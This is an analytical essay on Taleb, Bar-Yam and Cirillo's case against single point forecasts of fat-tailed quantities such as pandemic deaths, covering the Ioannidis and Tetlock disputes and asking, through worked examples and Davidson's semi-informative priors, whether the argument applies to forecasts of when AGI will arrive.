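# Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo on single point forecasts, and what their argument means for AI timelines

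## What the paper argues about pandemic forecasts

A point forecast gives a single number or date, with no range around it. In *On single point forecasts for fat-tailed variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2022) argued that point forecasts of pandemic deaths are meaningless, because the number of people pandemics kill depends largely on a few extreme cases. Nassim Nicholas Taleb is a former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, Yaneer Bar-Yam studies complex systems, and Pasquale Cirillo is a statistician. They wrote about COVID-19 and did not mention artificial intelligence. But AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, are also often presented to the public as a single year. Whether the same objection applies to them depends on which parts of it hold up.

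### The exchange of June 2020

The paper grew out of an organised debate between Taleb and John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist, who had become two of the most visible commentators on the pandemic. According to the International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), the organisers asked both men for blog posts on whether forecasting for COVID-19 had failed, published the posts together, and then invited longer papers in which the two sides could answer each other.

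*Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) lists several inaccurate forecasts. Projections for New York had the state needing up to 140,000 hospital beds and 40,000 intensive care units. On the April day when intensive care use first fell, the state had 18,569 COVID patients in hospital and 4,908 intensive care beds in use. A Massachusetts General Hospital model predicted over 23,000 deaths in Georgia within a month of reopening, but 896 people died. Even when forecasting the next day's deaths in each US state, four data-driven models came within 10% of the actual number less than a fifth of the time in most states.

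Ioannidis and his co-authors blamed poor data, wrong assumptions and groupthink, among other things, and they thought the errors had done harm. Hospitals kept wards empty for a wave of patients that mostly never came, and New York sent COVID patients to nursing homes to free hospital beds. They still wanted forecasting to continue, but they wanted forecasters to model whole distributions, count harms other than COVID deaths, and keep checking models against results. Ioannidis also acknowledged that his own April 2020 estimate of fewer than 40,000 US deaths that season was too low. The count was above 116,000 by late June, and *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* puts the later total at more than one million.

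In the companion post, Taleb (2020) wrote that both the forecasters and their critics were wrong, and that the forecasters would have been wrong "even if they got the prediction right". He meant that when rare extremes dominate a quantity, a single hit or miss gives almost no information about the method behind the forecast. The list of missed forecasts therefore proves about as little as a list of successful ones would.

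### Mean, median, mode and tail

A forecaster who reduces a distribution to one number has to choose between the mean, the median and the mode. The mean is the probability-weighted average, the median has half the probability on each side, and the mode is the single most likely value. For a bell curve the three are equal, so the choice hardly matters. Taleb and colleagues show how far apart they can be, using a log-normal distribution (one in which the logarithm of the variable follows a bell curve) where 85% of outcomes fall below the mean and half fall below 13% of it. If deaths in an epidemic followed that distribution with a mean of 100,000, the median would be 13,000 and the mode about 220, and a forecaster could defend any of the three as the "best" single number.

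The survival function S(x) is the probability that a variable exceeds x. A variable is fat-tailed when, for large x, its survival function falls only as a power of x, roughly as x^(−α). The exponent α is the tail index, and the smaller it is, the fatter the tail. When α = 1, an event twice as large is half as likely, but when α = 1/2, an event has to be four times as large to be half as likely. A log-normal variable can be very skewed, but it is not fat-tailed in this sense, because its survival function eventually falls faster than any power of x. In extreme value theory, statisticians estimate the shape of a tail from the largest observations and largely ignore the rest.

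### Seventy-two epidemics

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) provides the evidence that pandemic deaths have a tail index below 1. It lists 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The median death toll was 76,000, while the average was 4.9 million. The Black Death killed 137.5 million people, almost two-fifths of all the deaths on the list. If the distribution has a finite mean, the largest event's share of the total must shrink towards zero as the list grows, but Cirillo and Taleb saw no sign of that. They estimated a tail index of about 0.62 from the roughly 25 events that killed more than 200,000 people.

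There is an obvious difficulty. At an index below 1 the mean is infinite, yet no disease can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb handle this with a change of variable. They replace each death toll y by

z = L − H · log((H − y) / (H − L)),

where H is the world population, 7.7 billion, and L is the smallest toll they consider. For tolls far below H, the two variables practically coincide. As y approaches H, z runs off to infinity. They fit the power law to z, which has no ceiling, and then translate back to obtain a finite mean for y, which they call the "shadow mean". For epidemics above the 200,000 threshold it comes to 20.1 million deaths, against 13.9 million for the plain average of the recorded cases. So on the authors' own account the expected toll of a pandemic is a finite number, and the infinite mean belongs to a mathematical stand-in. What they can claim is that the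 average of past epidemics is a poor estimate of the expected toll, and probably a low one.

The index is also rather uncertain. Cirillo and Taleb report its inverse as 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52, so the critical value of 1 is little more than one standard error away. They concede in a footnote that more data might show that the mean is finite, but say the variance would still be infinite.

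Ioannidis and colleagues said the list of 72 epidemics showed "astounding selection bias." They argued that chroniclers remembered the worst epidemics, that the list has none that began in sub-Saharan Africa before 1920, and that thousands of outbreaks with more than 1,000 deaths may have left no record. Taleb and colleagues answered that extreme value theory studies extremes on purpose, and that missing small outbreaks cannot alter the shape of the tail. They also drew nine random samples of 30 epidemics from the list and found that the tail index was fairly stable and stayed below 1.

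That answer covers small outbreaks but not large ones. If historians have lost many epidemics that each killed half a million people, restoring them would thin the tail, and resampling cannot restore events missing from the list. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, made this point in a reanalysis of the same data, noting that the list contains only one event between 735 and 1485, the Black Death. He also found that a log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean, fits the 72 tolls as well as a power law does, and that simulated log-normal data reproduced the patterns Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of a fat tail. The estimated index rose from 0.34 to above 1 as he restricted the data to larger epidemics. Corral argues that the historical record cannot establish a fat tail, though he thinks one is plausible on theoretical grounds. In a simple model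 where each case infects about one other person, which is roughly where countermeasures might hold a large epidemic, the index is 1/2.

Even if epidemic deaths follow Corral's fitted log-normal, which has a finite mean, 72 cases are far too few to estimate that mean from a simple average. The distribution is so spread out that, for an epidemic that has already killed a million people, it gives an expected final toll of about 109 million, whereas the historical cases above a million average 21 million.

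### What happens to the average

The law of large numbers is the theorem that the average of many independent draws approaches the mean, if the mean exists. For a variable that is never negative, the mean equals the area under the survival function S(x), the probability that the variable exceeds x. Suppose S(x) = x^(−α) for x above 1. With α = 2, the area beyond 1 is finite, so the mean exists. With α = 1/2, the area between 1 and some large M is 2(√M − 1), which grows without limit as M grows. The area also diverges for every other α up to and including 1. The average of draws from such a variable never converges, because eventually a new record is large enough to raise it again. Capping the variable at M makes the mean finite but dependent on M. At α = 1/2, raising M fourfold roughly doubles the mean.

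Taleb and colleagues therefore call any variable with α of 1 or below "simply not forecastable". Between 1 and 2, the mean exists but the variance is infinite, and the sample average converges very slowly. They propose treating any variable with α up to 2.5 as unforecastable in practice. They present the 2.5 cutoff as a rule of thumb, based on how much data anyone can hope to collect.

Their example of slow convergence is the "80/20" distribution, familiar from wealth statistics, which has α of about 1.13. According to Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), it takes 10¹⁴ draws from this distribution to make the average as reliable as the average of 30 draws from a normal distribution. With normal data, four times as many observations halve the error of the average. At α = 1.13, the error shrinks only as n^−0.115, where n is the number of observations, so halving it takes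 roughly 400 times as many. The book also simulates estimates of the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, at α = 1.1, where the true value is 0.833. The usual formula gave 0.711 on average from samples of 1,000 and only 0.802 from samples of ten million.

If the tail index is anywhere near Cirillo and Taleb's estimate, the historical average is no guide to the next pandemic. A reliable average would require data on something like ten million pandemics, which nobody will ever have.

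### Small errors in a growth rate

Taleb and his co-authors also give a second argument for the fat tail, which doesn't rely on historical records of pandemics. An epidemic multiplies in its early phase, so its size depends exponentially on its growth rate. They simplify this to X = e^r, where X is the epidemic's size and r, the total growth, follows an exponential distribution with rate λ = 1/2. This distribution has a mean of 2, and large values of r quickly become rare.

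X exceeds x exactly when r exceeds log x, which happens with probability e^(−λ log x) = x^(−λ). So X has a power-law tail with α = λ = 1/2. Half of all outcomes lie below 4, but one in a hundred exceeds 10,000 and one in a thousand exceeds a million. A forecaster who put the average growth of 2 into the formula would report e², about 7, although the expected value of X is infinite. When Taleb and colleagues simulated a million draws, a single draw dominated the sample of X, although the histogram of r looked unremarkable.

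The result depends on r having an exponential distribution. If r is normally distributed instead, X is log-normal and has a finite mean. If r has an upper limit, as it eventually must in a finite population, X has one too. A weaker result holds much more generally: symmetric uncertainty about the growth rate raises the expected toll. For example, if total growth is equally likely to be 8 or 12, the average outcome is about 83,000, nearly four times the outcome at the average growth of 10. The two camps agree on this point. Ioannidis and colleagues list exponentiated variables among the causes of forecasting failure and give the remedy as "inherently impossible to fix".

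### Forecasts that change behaviour

Deaths also depend on how people respond to a forecast. If a frightening forecast keeps people at home, it will turn out too high. In June 2020 Anthony Fauci, then the best-known US government scientist on the pandemic, warned that infections could reach 100,000 a day. Taleb and colleagues read this as a signal of what might happen if nobody acted, and think it is a mistake to judge such a warning by how many infections followed.

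Ioannidis and his co-authors rightly warn that a modeller can explain away any overestimate by crediting the lockdown. But they also show that next-day forecasts failed, and a forecast can hardly change who dies the next day. Over months, forecasts do affect outcomes, so their later accuracy is weaker evidence for or against them. A forecaster can reduce this problem by stating which policy the forecast assumes, but if the government does something else, nobody observes the outcome needed to test the forecast.

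### Planning for the tail

Taleb and his co-authors conclude that governments should plan for extremes and act before the evidence is complete, and they quote traders' lore: "If you must panic, it pays to panic early". Their model is the Netherlands, where engineers size the dykes for extreme sea levels rather than average ones. They limit the rule to risks that multiply and threaten whole systems. Ioannidis had compared the COVID risk of people under 65 with the risk of driving to work, and they replied that car crashes are not contagious. They preferred early and fairly cheap measures, such as border quarantines, masks and limits on superspreading events, and regarded lockdowns as a consequence of having skipped them.

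Ioannidis and colleagues considered better-safe-than-sorry responses legitimate while little is known about a virus, but they objected to extending that justification indefinitely. They wrote that fire insurance makes sense at a reasonable price, but a prolonged lockdown may be like a policy that costs more than the house. They asked whether a government should prepare for a one-in-a-thousand case or something far rarer. They also wanted the extreme harms of lockdowns considered alongside those of the virus, citing an estimate of 1.4 million additional tuberculosis deaths from prolonged lockdowns by 2025.

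A fat tail is a reason to worry about the worst outcomes, but it justifies early measures only with the further premise that they do little harm compared with what they prevent. The two sides accept that premise for masks but disagree about it for long lockdowns. They also disagree about how much learning about a disease helps. Taleb and colleagues hold that the tail keeps its properties as knowledge accumulates, which seems too strong. A tail estimated from 72 epidemics describes epidemics as a class. Once doctors know how lethal a particular virus is at each age, the plausible range of outcomes for that virus narrows, even if mutation leaves some uncertainty.

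### Would a full distribution do better?

The natural fix is to replace the single number with a distributional forecast, which assigns probabilities to the whole range of outcomes. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, took up the debate in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020). He cited a columnist who had criticised the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson by treating the upper bounds of past forecasts as predictions and noting that fewer people had died, although outcomes usually fall below an upper bound. Gelman regretfully agreed with Taleb on the main issue: "point forecasts are close to useless, and distributional forecasts are really hard."

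Later evaluations support both halves of that sentence. Around two-thirds of the case-forecasting models listed by the US Centers for Disease Control did worse than assuming that case numbers would not change, according to *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*. Ranges also did badly. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* covers some 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams, and in the growth phases of three large waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside intervals that should have contained 95% of them. For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), Recchia, Freeman and colleagues asked 140 British experts in April 2020 for point estimates and 75% ranges, and the experts substantially underestimated the pandemic's size. These evaluations don't test for fat tails, since forecasters can also be overconfident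 about thin-tailed quantities.

Taleb and colleagues thought Gelman was too optimistic. They answered that distributional forecasts are often uninformative as well as hard to make. A distribution built from observed frequencies stops at the largest event so far and misses the part of the tail that matters most. Small errors in probability can also change the expected death toll a great deal. For example, an error of one in a thousand in the chance of a pandemic that kills 100 million people shifts the expected toll by 100,000. They make a similar complaint about "superforecasting" tournaments. They would rather estimate the tail index and extrapolate from it. But a full distribution with a fat tail also gives some probability to events larger than any on record, and Ioannidis and his co-authors had pointed out that the Bayesian models they recommend can have fat tails. Estimates of the tail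 index are not especially reliable either, given how Corral's changed.

Ioannidis and his co-authors also complained that Taleb was attacking a straw man, since serious modellers never summarise a skewed distribution by one number. That is a fair description of good practice, but it fits less well with their own account of New York, where officials prepared for a specific number of beds.

Taleb and colleagues open their list of main statements with the claim that predicting a single fat-tailed quantity violates both common sense and probability theory. Probability theory supports only the narrower claim that the mean can't be forecast when the tail index is 1 or below, because then no mean exists. But every distribution has a median, and, as Ioannidis and colleagues pointed out, the probability that X lies between two given values exists whether or not the mean does. In the growth-rate example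 the median is exactly 4, and 400 draws would typically locate it to within about 10%. Taleb and his co-authors themselves grant that the survival function can be forecastable where the mean is not. Their objection to the median therefore has to be practical. A government that builds hospital capacity for the median epidemic will run short in half of all epidemics, and the median doesn't show how large the shortfall will be.

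## Whether a good probability is enough: the dispute with Tetlock

If forecasters can estimate the chance of crossing a threshold even where no mean exists, they could forecast that chance instead of the mean. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has spent much of his career measuring how well people estimate such chances. His team won forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, partly by finding people who were unusually good at estimating the probabilities of world events, whom he called superforecasters. Taleb and colleagues dismiss the programme as a "masquerade". They accept that people can forecast yes-or-no questions and that tournaments can score the forecasts. But they argue that the harm from a pandemic or a war depends on how far it goes beyond any threshold, which the probability of crossing the threshold doesn't measure. They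 note that insurers hedge against the average loss beyond a threshold.

Taleb and Tetlock had once tried to work on the problem together. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), they distinguished "binaries", which have a yes-or-no payoff, from "vanilla" exposures, whose payoff varies with the size of the event, and warned that covering a vanilla exposure with binary bets could be disastrous. Tetlock now cites the paper as a recognition that the two approaches complement each other. Taleb says it means the exact opposite, and that this is why he refused to take part in the intelligence tournaments.

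### From probability to expected harm

In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) describes a trader who expected the market to rise but had bet on a fall. His boss was furious, but the trader was consistent. If the market has, for instance, a 70% chance of rising 1% and a 30% chance of falling 10%, the average move is a fall of 2.3%.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, put the general point in a formula. Let P_K be the probability that a variable X exceeds a threshold K, which is the survival function at K. Let G_K be the tail expectation, the total expected impact from outcomes beyond K, counting their size as well as their probability. If harm is simply proportional to X, then

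G_K = K · P_K + ∫ P_x dx, with the integral running from K to infinity.

The first term would be the expected harm if every event beyond the threshold had size exactly K. The integral adds the expected excess over K. Forecasting whether an event will exceed K helps estimate the first term but does not determine the integral.

For a Pareto tail, where P_x = P_K · (K/x)^α, the integral equals K · P_K / (α − 1) as long as the tail index α is above 1. The sum is then

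G_K = K · P_K · α/(α − 1).

If K = 100 and P_K = 0.001, the first term is 0.1 whatever the shape of the tail. The tail expectation is 0.15 at α = 3 and 1.1 at α = 1.1, more than seven times as much, but a forecaster who knew the exact probability would answer 0.001 in both cases. At α = 1 or below, the tail expectation is infinite unless something caps the harm.

With a bell curve, the omission hardly matters. Taleb calculates that G_K is 1.36 times K · P_K at a threshold with a one-in-ten chance of being exceeded, and 1.06 times at one in ten thousand. For a Pareto tail with α = 1.1, the ratio is 11 at every threshold, so K · P_K is no better an approximation at higher thresholds.

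Probability and expected harm can also move in opposite directions, so someone who follows only the probability may think the danger has fallen when the expected harm has risen. Suppose X is log-normal with a fixed mean. When the standard deviation of log X rises from 1 to 3, the probability of exceeding the mean falls from 31% to 7%, but the tail expectation above the mean rises from 69% to 93% of the mean.

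Taleb gives a real example of the same confusion. In 2007 the bank Morgan Stanley decided to hedge against a "collapse" in the property market, and took positions that would gain from a mild decline but lose heavily in a severe one. It had treated collapse as a single event, but under a fat-tailed distribution collapses have no typical size.

### What the tournaments were for

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that they had never set out to estimate tails. The sponsors wanted intelligence analysts to give better probabilities on questions that would resolve soon, such as whether the Assad regime would fall in 2013. The organisers chose questions whose answers experts put between 10% and 90% likely, because nobody can show much skill on questions that are hopeless or obvious. They judged forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated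 probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and over four years and more than 400 questions, the superforecasting team's scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of a control group, rival research teams and a prediction market of analysts with classified information.

That is good evidence of skill at the task. A forecaster can lose at most one point on any question, so results from a few hundred questions do much to distinguish skill from luck. Taleb objects that losses in the world have no such limit, so a good average score doesn't necessarily show skill at limiting them.

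Tetlock and his co-authors argue that accuracy and caution are complementary. They borrow a framework from signal detection theory, in which a forecaster raises an alarm whenever the evidence passes some level. Lowering the level catches more real threats and raises more false alarms. Better forecasters get fewer false alarms for the same number of threats caught. Their hypothetical figures, which they base loosely on tournament results, are these:

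| Real threats caught | False-alarm rate, superforecasters | False-alarm rate, regular forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

On this account, a policymaker makes the value judgment about how cautious to be, and good forecasting means fewer false alarms at that level of caution. The benefit shrinks at the high level of caution Taleb wants. Someone who insists on catching 99% of threats will sound the alarm nearly all the time with either group's forecasts, though superforecasters would still clear 10% of the harmless cases and regular forecasters only 4%.

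The figures also assume that the events are fairly common. If only one situation in a thousand were a real threat, superforecasters with the first row's rates would raise about 320 false alarms for every threat they caught, even if they remained just as skilled. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much damage a missed threat would do, but the framework treats all threats as equally large. It therefore needs something like G_K before it can be used to set the alarm threshold.

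Ignoring false alarms doesn't solve the problem either. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that judging forecasters only on the extreme events that happened rewards those who always predict calamity. Judging precautionary warnings only on the disasters that happened would introduce the same bias.

### Choosing what to fear

Tetlock and his co-authors make a stronger argument when they ask how anyone decides which catastrophes to guard against. Taleb and colleagues had granted that some risk claims are frivolous, and their precautionary rule covers only systemic risks. But people have also told worst-case stories about systemic harm from genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider. A government that takes some of these stories seriously and dismisses others is making a probability judgment, whether or not it writes down a number. Tetlock had made a similar point on Twitter in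 April 2020, saying that nobody can prepare for every possible threat, so someone has to set priorities, which requires probabilities.

They ask what a prudent US president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. Taleb's own work helps to answer this. Cirillo and Taleb estimate a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people. If the forecast concerned an epidemic of that kind, the expected deaths would rise from about 200,000 to about two million. Calculating this requires both the forecaster's probability and the tail estimate of the death toll.

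### Skill at rare events

This only works if forecasters can tell 1% from 10%, or 0.1% from 1%. Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events get rarer. Nobody had tested whether their selection and training could produce teams able to handle tail risks, and they say that neither side knows how rare events must be before the methods stop helping.

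It is hard to test whether a forecaster's probabilities for rare events are accurate. Suppose fifty unrelated catastrophes each have a true chance of 1%. There is a 60% chance that none of them happens, and in that case a forecaster who said 0.1% every time gets a better Brier score than one who correctly said 1%. The two scores also differ by only about 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

For rarer and larger events, Tetlock and his co-authors suggest asking for whole distributions and using logarithmic scores, which heavily penalize giving a tiny probability to something that then happens. This would help with particular thresholds, but it can't show whose tail is right. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe, and both the Brier and the logarithmic score qualify. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess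 tail properties*, proved that no proper scoring rule can separate forecasts by their tail index, even when forecasters submit the entire distribution. Roughly, a forecast can be right up to some remote point and wrong beyond it, and the more remote the point, the less the error changes the average score. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) strengthens the result and proposes a separate check on the tail. The limit also applies to forecasts from extreme value theory, so Taleb can't use such scores to show that his preferred method is better.

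Tetlock has since worked on the problem himself. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the aim of producing usable forecasts of existential risk, because feedback is slow and good proxies are hard to find. In the tournament that Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, and neither group materially changed the other's views. Most of the existential-risk forecasts for 2030 were very low, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* If no catastrophe happens by the end of 2030, that will be little evidence of whether the forecasters who said 0.1% were more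 accurate than those who said 1%.

### The 2023 rejoinder

In their reply, Taleb, Richman, Marcos Carreira and James Sharpe deny that the two programmes are complementary. Their new result is that a small absolute error in a probability near zero can mean an unbounded error in the event size calculated from it. Planners often make this calculation, as Dutch engineers do when they build a dyke for a flood of a given rarity. Under a power law, halving the probability multiplies the size by 2^(1/α), which is 1.26 at α = 3 but about 3 at α = 0.62, Cirillo and Taleb's estimate for epidemics. The size grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

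They treat the estimated probability as a random quantity with a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The expected threshold is finite only if α is greater than 1/a. Under total ignorance, when every probability is equally likely, a = 1 and the expected threshold is infinite for any α up to 1.

The result is correct, but it doesn't support their conclusion that skill at predicting P_K gives no information about G_K. For a given average estimate, a rises as the estimate becomes more precise. At α = 0.62, the expected threshold becomes finite once a passes 1.61, and an estimate of 1% with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points has a = 2. So by their formula, more accurate probabilities can turn an infinite expected error into a finite one. A tournament question also fixes the threshold in advance, so an error in P_K causes only a proportional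 error in G_K, as long as the shape of the tail doesn't change. The log-normal example shows what goes wrong when it does, which is a good reason to estimate the shape as well.

Taleb and his co-authors make a stronger point when they ask whether refining the probability of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any decision. If a government can pay to avert a loss, paying makes sense when the probability of the loss exceeds the cost divided by the loss. The refinement therefore matters only if that ratio lies between 15% and 17%. A move from 1% to 10% would affect far more decisions, but Tetlock and his co-authors offer it as a thought experiment. They don't document a case in which a better tournament forecast led a government to act differently, so the rejoinder's request for one is fair.

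Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo never explain how to rank threats without probabilities. They say decision-makers need to know the shape of the whole distribution and understand what generates it. The shape shows how bad a war could be relative to smaller wars, but a government with a limited budget also has to know how likely that war is.

Both sides also asked for evidence that could do little to settle the dispute. Tetlock and his co-authors challenged Taleb to disclose the returns of his tail-hedging strategies. Taleb and his co-authors answered that a single track record proves nothing, and then asked why the superforecasters weren't rich.

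### AI forecasters

Good probabilities on standard questions have since become easy to get. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in November 2026 that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on such questions (*The AI Forecasting Agenda*). Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

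The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a similar result for its own benchmark, though the human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, and that the benchmark lacks the emerging risks and sparse-data problems that Good Judgment's clients bring. Taleb and Tetlock disagree about those kinds of questions. The institute did not plan to add quantile questions, which ask for the spread of an outcome, until autumn 2026. It had earlier tested AI systems on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another occurs, and they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Alexander expects a better measurement within months.

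An AI system can answer questions about a hundred thresholds as easily as one, so it can estimate much of a survival function. But almost no outcomes will be available to check its estimates for the highest thresholds.

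## Does the argument reach forecasts of when AI will arrive?

No one, including Taleb and his colleagues, appears to have published an application of their paper to AI dates. The nearest attempts use Taleb's older work. *AGI as a black swan event*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies his idea of rare, dominating events to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any mental task as well as a person. Its examples of long-tailed quantities are book sales, war deaths and personal wealth. These are all sizes, and dates may behave differently.

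Another of Taleb's arguments applies directly to inventions. In *The Black Swan* he points out that a Stone Age thinker who could foresee the wheel would already be well on the way to building one. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, criticises the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi for taking this idea too far. She had argued that because nobody knows how to build a machine smarter than people, claims that AI will probably reach that point by 2030 are baseless, and there is no rational basis for concern. Häggström replies that one could use the same reasoning to dismiss every technology that doesn't exist yet. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford called atomic power "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Not knowing how an invention will work is a reason to spread probability over more dates, including early ones.

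According to InternetUA's *Насім Талеб про пастку фондового ринку та наївні інвестиції в ШІ* (2026), Taleb said in October 2026 that nobody can predict which innovations will make AI effective, but he was warning people against buying AI stocks. We have to work out from the mathematics whether the 2020 argument applies to dates.

### A waiting time with no mean

Here is an invented example. Suppose that some measure of AI ability, such as the length of the tasks a system can complete, must double 12 times before AGI arrives, and that it doubles g times a year. The wait in years is

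T = 12/g.

Suppose also that the forecaster doesn't know g and considers every value between 0 and 3 equally likely. The wait exceeds t years when g is below 12/t, so

P(T > t) = 4/t, for t of 4 or more.

This is a power law with a tail index of 1. The mode is 4 years, the shortest possible wait. The median is 8 years and the 90th percentile is 40, but a tail index of 1 makes the mean infinite. If the forecaster counts every wait longer than a century as exactly 100 years, the mean is 4 + 4 · ln(100/4), or about 17 years. With a cutoff of 1,000 years, it is about 26. Taleb and colleagues would call this variable unforecastable, although the formula gives an exact probability of arrival by any year.

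In their pandemic model the fat tail came from unusually fast growth, but in forecasts of when AI will arrive it comes from unusually slow growth. Ordinary errors in the growth rate also change a forecast date much less than a forecast size. If ability doubles 1.65 times a year instead of 1.5, then after eight years it is 2.3 times as high as expected, but the wait shortens only from 8 years to 7.3. The argument about exponential growth therefore applies more strongly to forecasts of how capable AI will be in a given year.

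The infinite mean depends entirely on the probability given to near-stagnation. In the example there is one chance in 30 that ability doubles less than once a decade, and one in 300 that it doubles less than once a century. Other assumptions about g give these results:

| Doublings a year | Median wait (years) | 90th percentile (years) | Mean (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 3 | 8 | 40 | infinite |
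| Uniform between 0.01 and 3 | 8 | 39 | 23 |
| Uniform between 0.25 and 3 | 7.4 | 23 | 11 |
| Between 0 and 3, with density proportional to g | 5.7 | 13 | 8 |
| Log-normal, median 1.5 | 8 | 40 | 18 |

Any positive minimum growth rate removes the power-law tail because it limits how long the wait can be. With at least one doubling every four years, the wait is at most 48 years. In the fourth row, very slow growth is possible but less likely than fast growth, and the tail index α is 2. The wait then has a finite mean but infinite variance, because the p-th moment of a fat-tailed variable exists only when α exceeds p. If the growth rate is log-normal, the wait is log-normal too, and all its moments are finite.

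The first and last rows have the same median and 90th percentile. They differ on unlikely outcomes, such as a wait of more than 1,000 years, which has a probability of one in 250 under the uniform rate and about one in 16,000 under the log-normal. No record of AI progress could show which is right, and hardly any decision depends on the difference.

The example also assumes that g never changes, and the result depends heavily on this. If g is redrawn every ten years, a slow decade can be followed by a fast one, and the chance of waiting more than 30 years drops from 13% to about 1%. The tail is fat only if slow progress persists. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord, an Oxford philosopher who works on AI governance, gives some reasons why progress might slow. Part of the past growth in computing power came from companies spending more and redirecting existing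 chips, which they can't do indefinitely. He also favours a moratorium on superintelligence, and thinks a long one might become easier to maintain over time. A successful moratorium could hold g near zero for decades.

Uncertainty about how far there is to go has a different effect, because it can make early arrival more likely without changing the chance of a long wait. Ord notes that even if the trend in task length continues perfectly, nobody knows what length corresponds to AGI. Suppose the number of doublings needed is equally likely to be 6 or 18, which still averages 12. The chance of waiting more than t years remains 4/t from six years onwards, but the chance of arrival within four years rises from zero to 25%.

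### The tail in Davidson's priors

A well-known forecasting model has the same kind of tail. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asked what someone should have believed about AGI if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI research since 1956 and that it had not yet succeeded. He started from Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with an unknown but constant chance of success. After n failures, the rule puts the chance of success in the next year at 1/(n + 2). With 64 failures by 2020, this gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the rule would also have given the founders of the field absurdly high chances of success, 50% in their first year and 91% within ten years.

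Davidson's remedy was to set the first year's chance separately, at 1/N. After n failures the chance for the next year becomes

1/(N + n/v),

where v, the number of "virtual successes", controls how slowly failure lowers the estimate. His central choice was N = 300 and v = 1. Multiplying the yearly chances of failure then gives a probability of 299/(299 + n) that AGI has still not arrived after n years. For large n this falls as 1/n, so the tail index is 1 again and the mean is infinite. Davidson says in an appendix that every version of his rule approaches a power law whose index equals v, a result he checked by simulation. He favoured values of v between 0.5 and 1, all of which imply an infinite mean.

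The cause is the same as in the doubling example. The yearly chance of success may be very close to zero, and this looks more likely the longer the failures go on. Davidson defends this behaviour by comparing it with the alternatives. If the waiting time followed a bell curve, then after 500 years of failure the forecaster would grow more confident each year that success would come in the next. With a fixed yearly chance of 1/300, even 10,000 years of failure would leave the forecaster's estimate unchanged. A fat tail seems a reasonable way to treat failure as evidence that the problem is hard.

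The fat tail also makes very little difference to forecasts for the next few decades. With a first-year chance of 1/300, Davidson's basic rule gives a 4.2% probability of AGI by 2036. Letting v go to infinity removes the fat tail and raises the probability to 5.2%. Changing the first-year chance matters far more, since 1/1,000 gives 1.5% and 1/100 gives 8.9%. This suggests that forecasters concerned with the next 15 years should spend little time on the tail index.

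Davidson's final estimates, which also accounted for researchers and computing power, were an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. They are now mainly of historical interest because he deliberately left out how close AI systems were to AGI and how fast they were improving. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) converts the same distribution into dates, with a 10% chance of AGI by about 2044 and a median after 2100. Reporting only the median would have left out the 10% chance of AGI within about 22 years.

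### What a median date can rest on

Forecasters who give a single year for AGI usually mean the median, and the infinite mean doesn't undermine a median forecast. In the doubling example, the median wait is 8 years regardless of the far tail. It follows directly from the median growth rate of 1.5, but the mean wait can't be derived from the mean growth rate in the same way.

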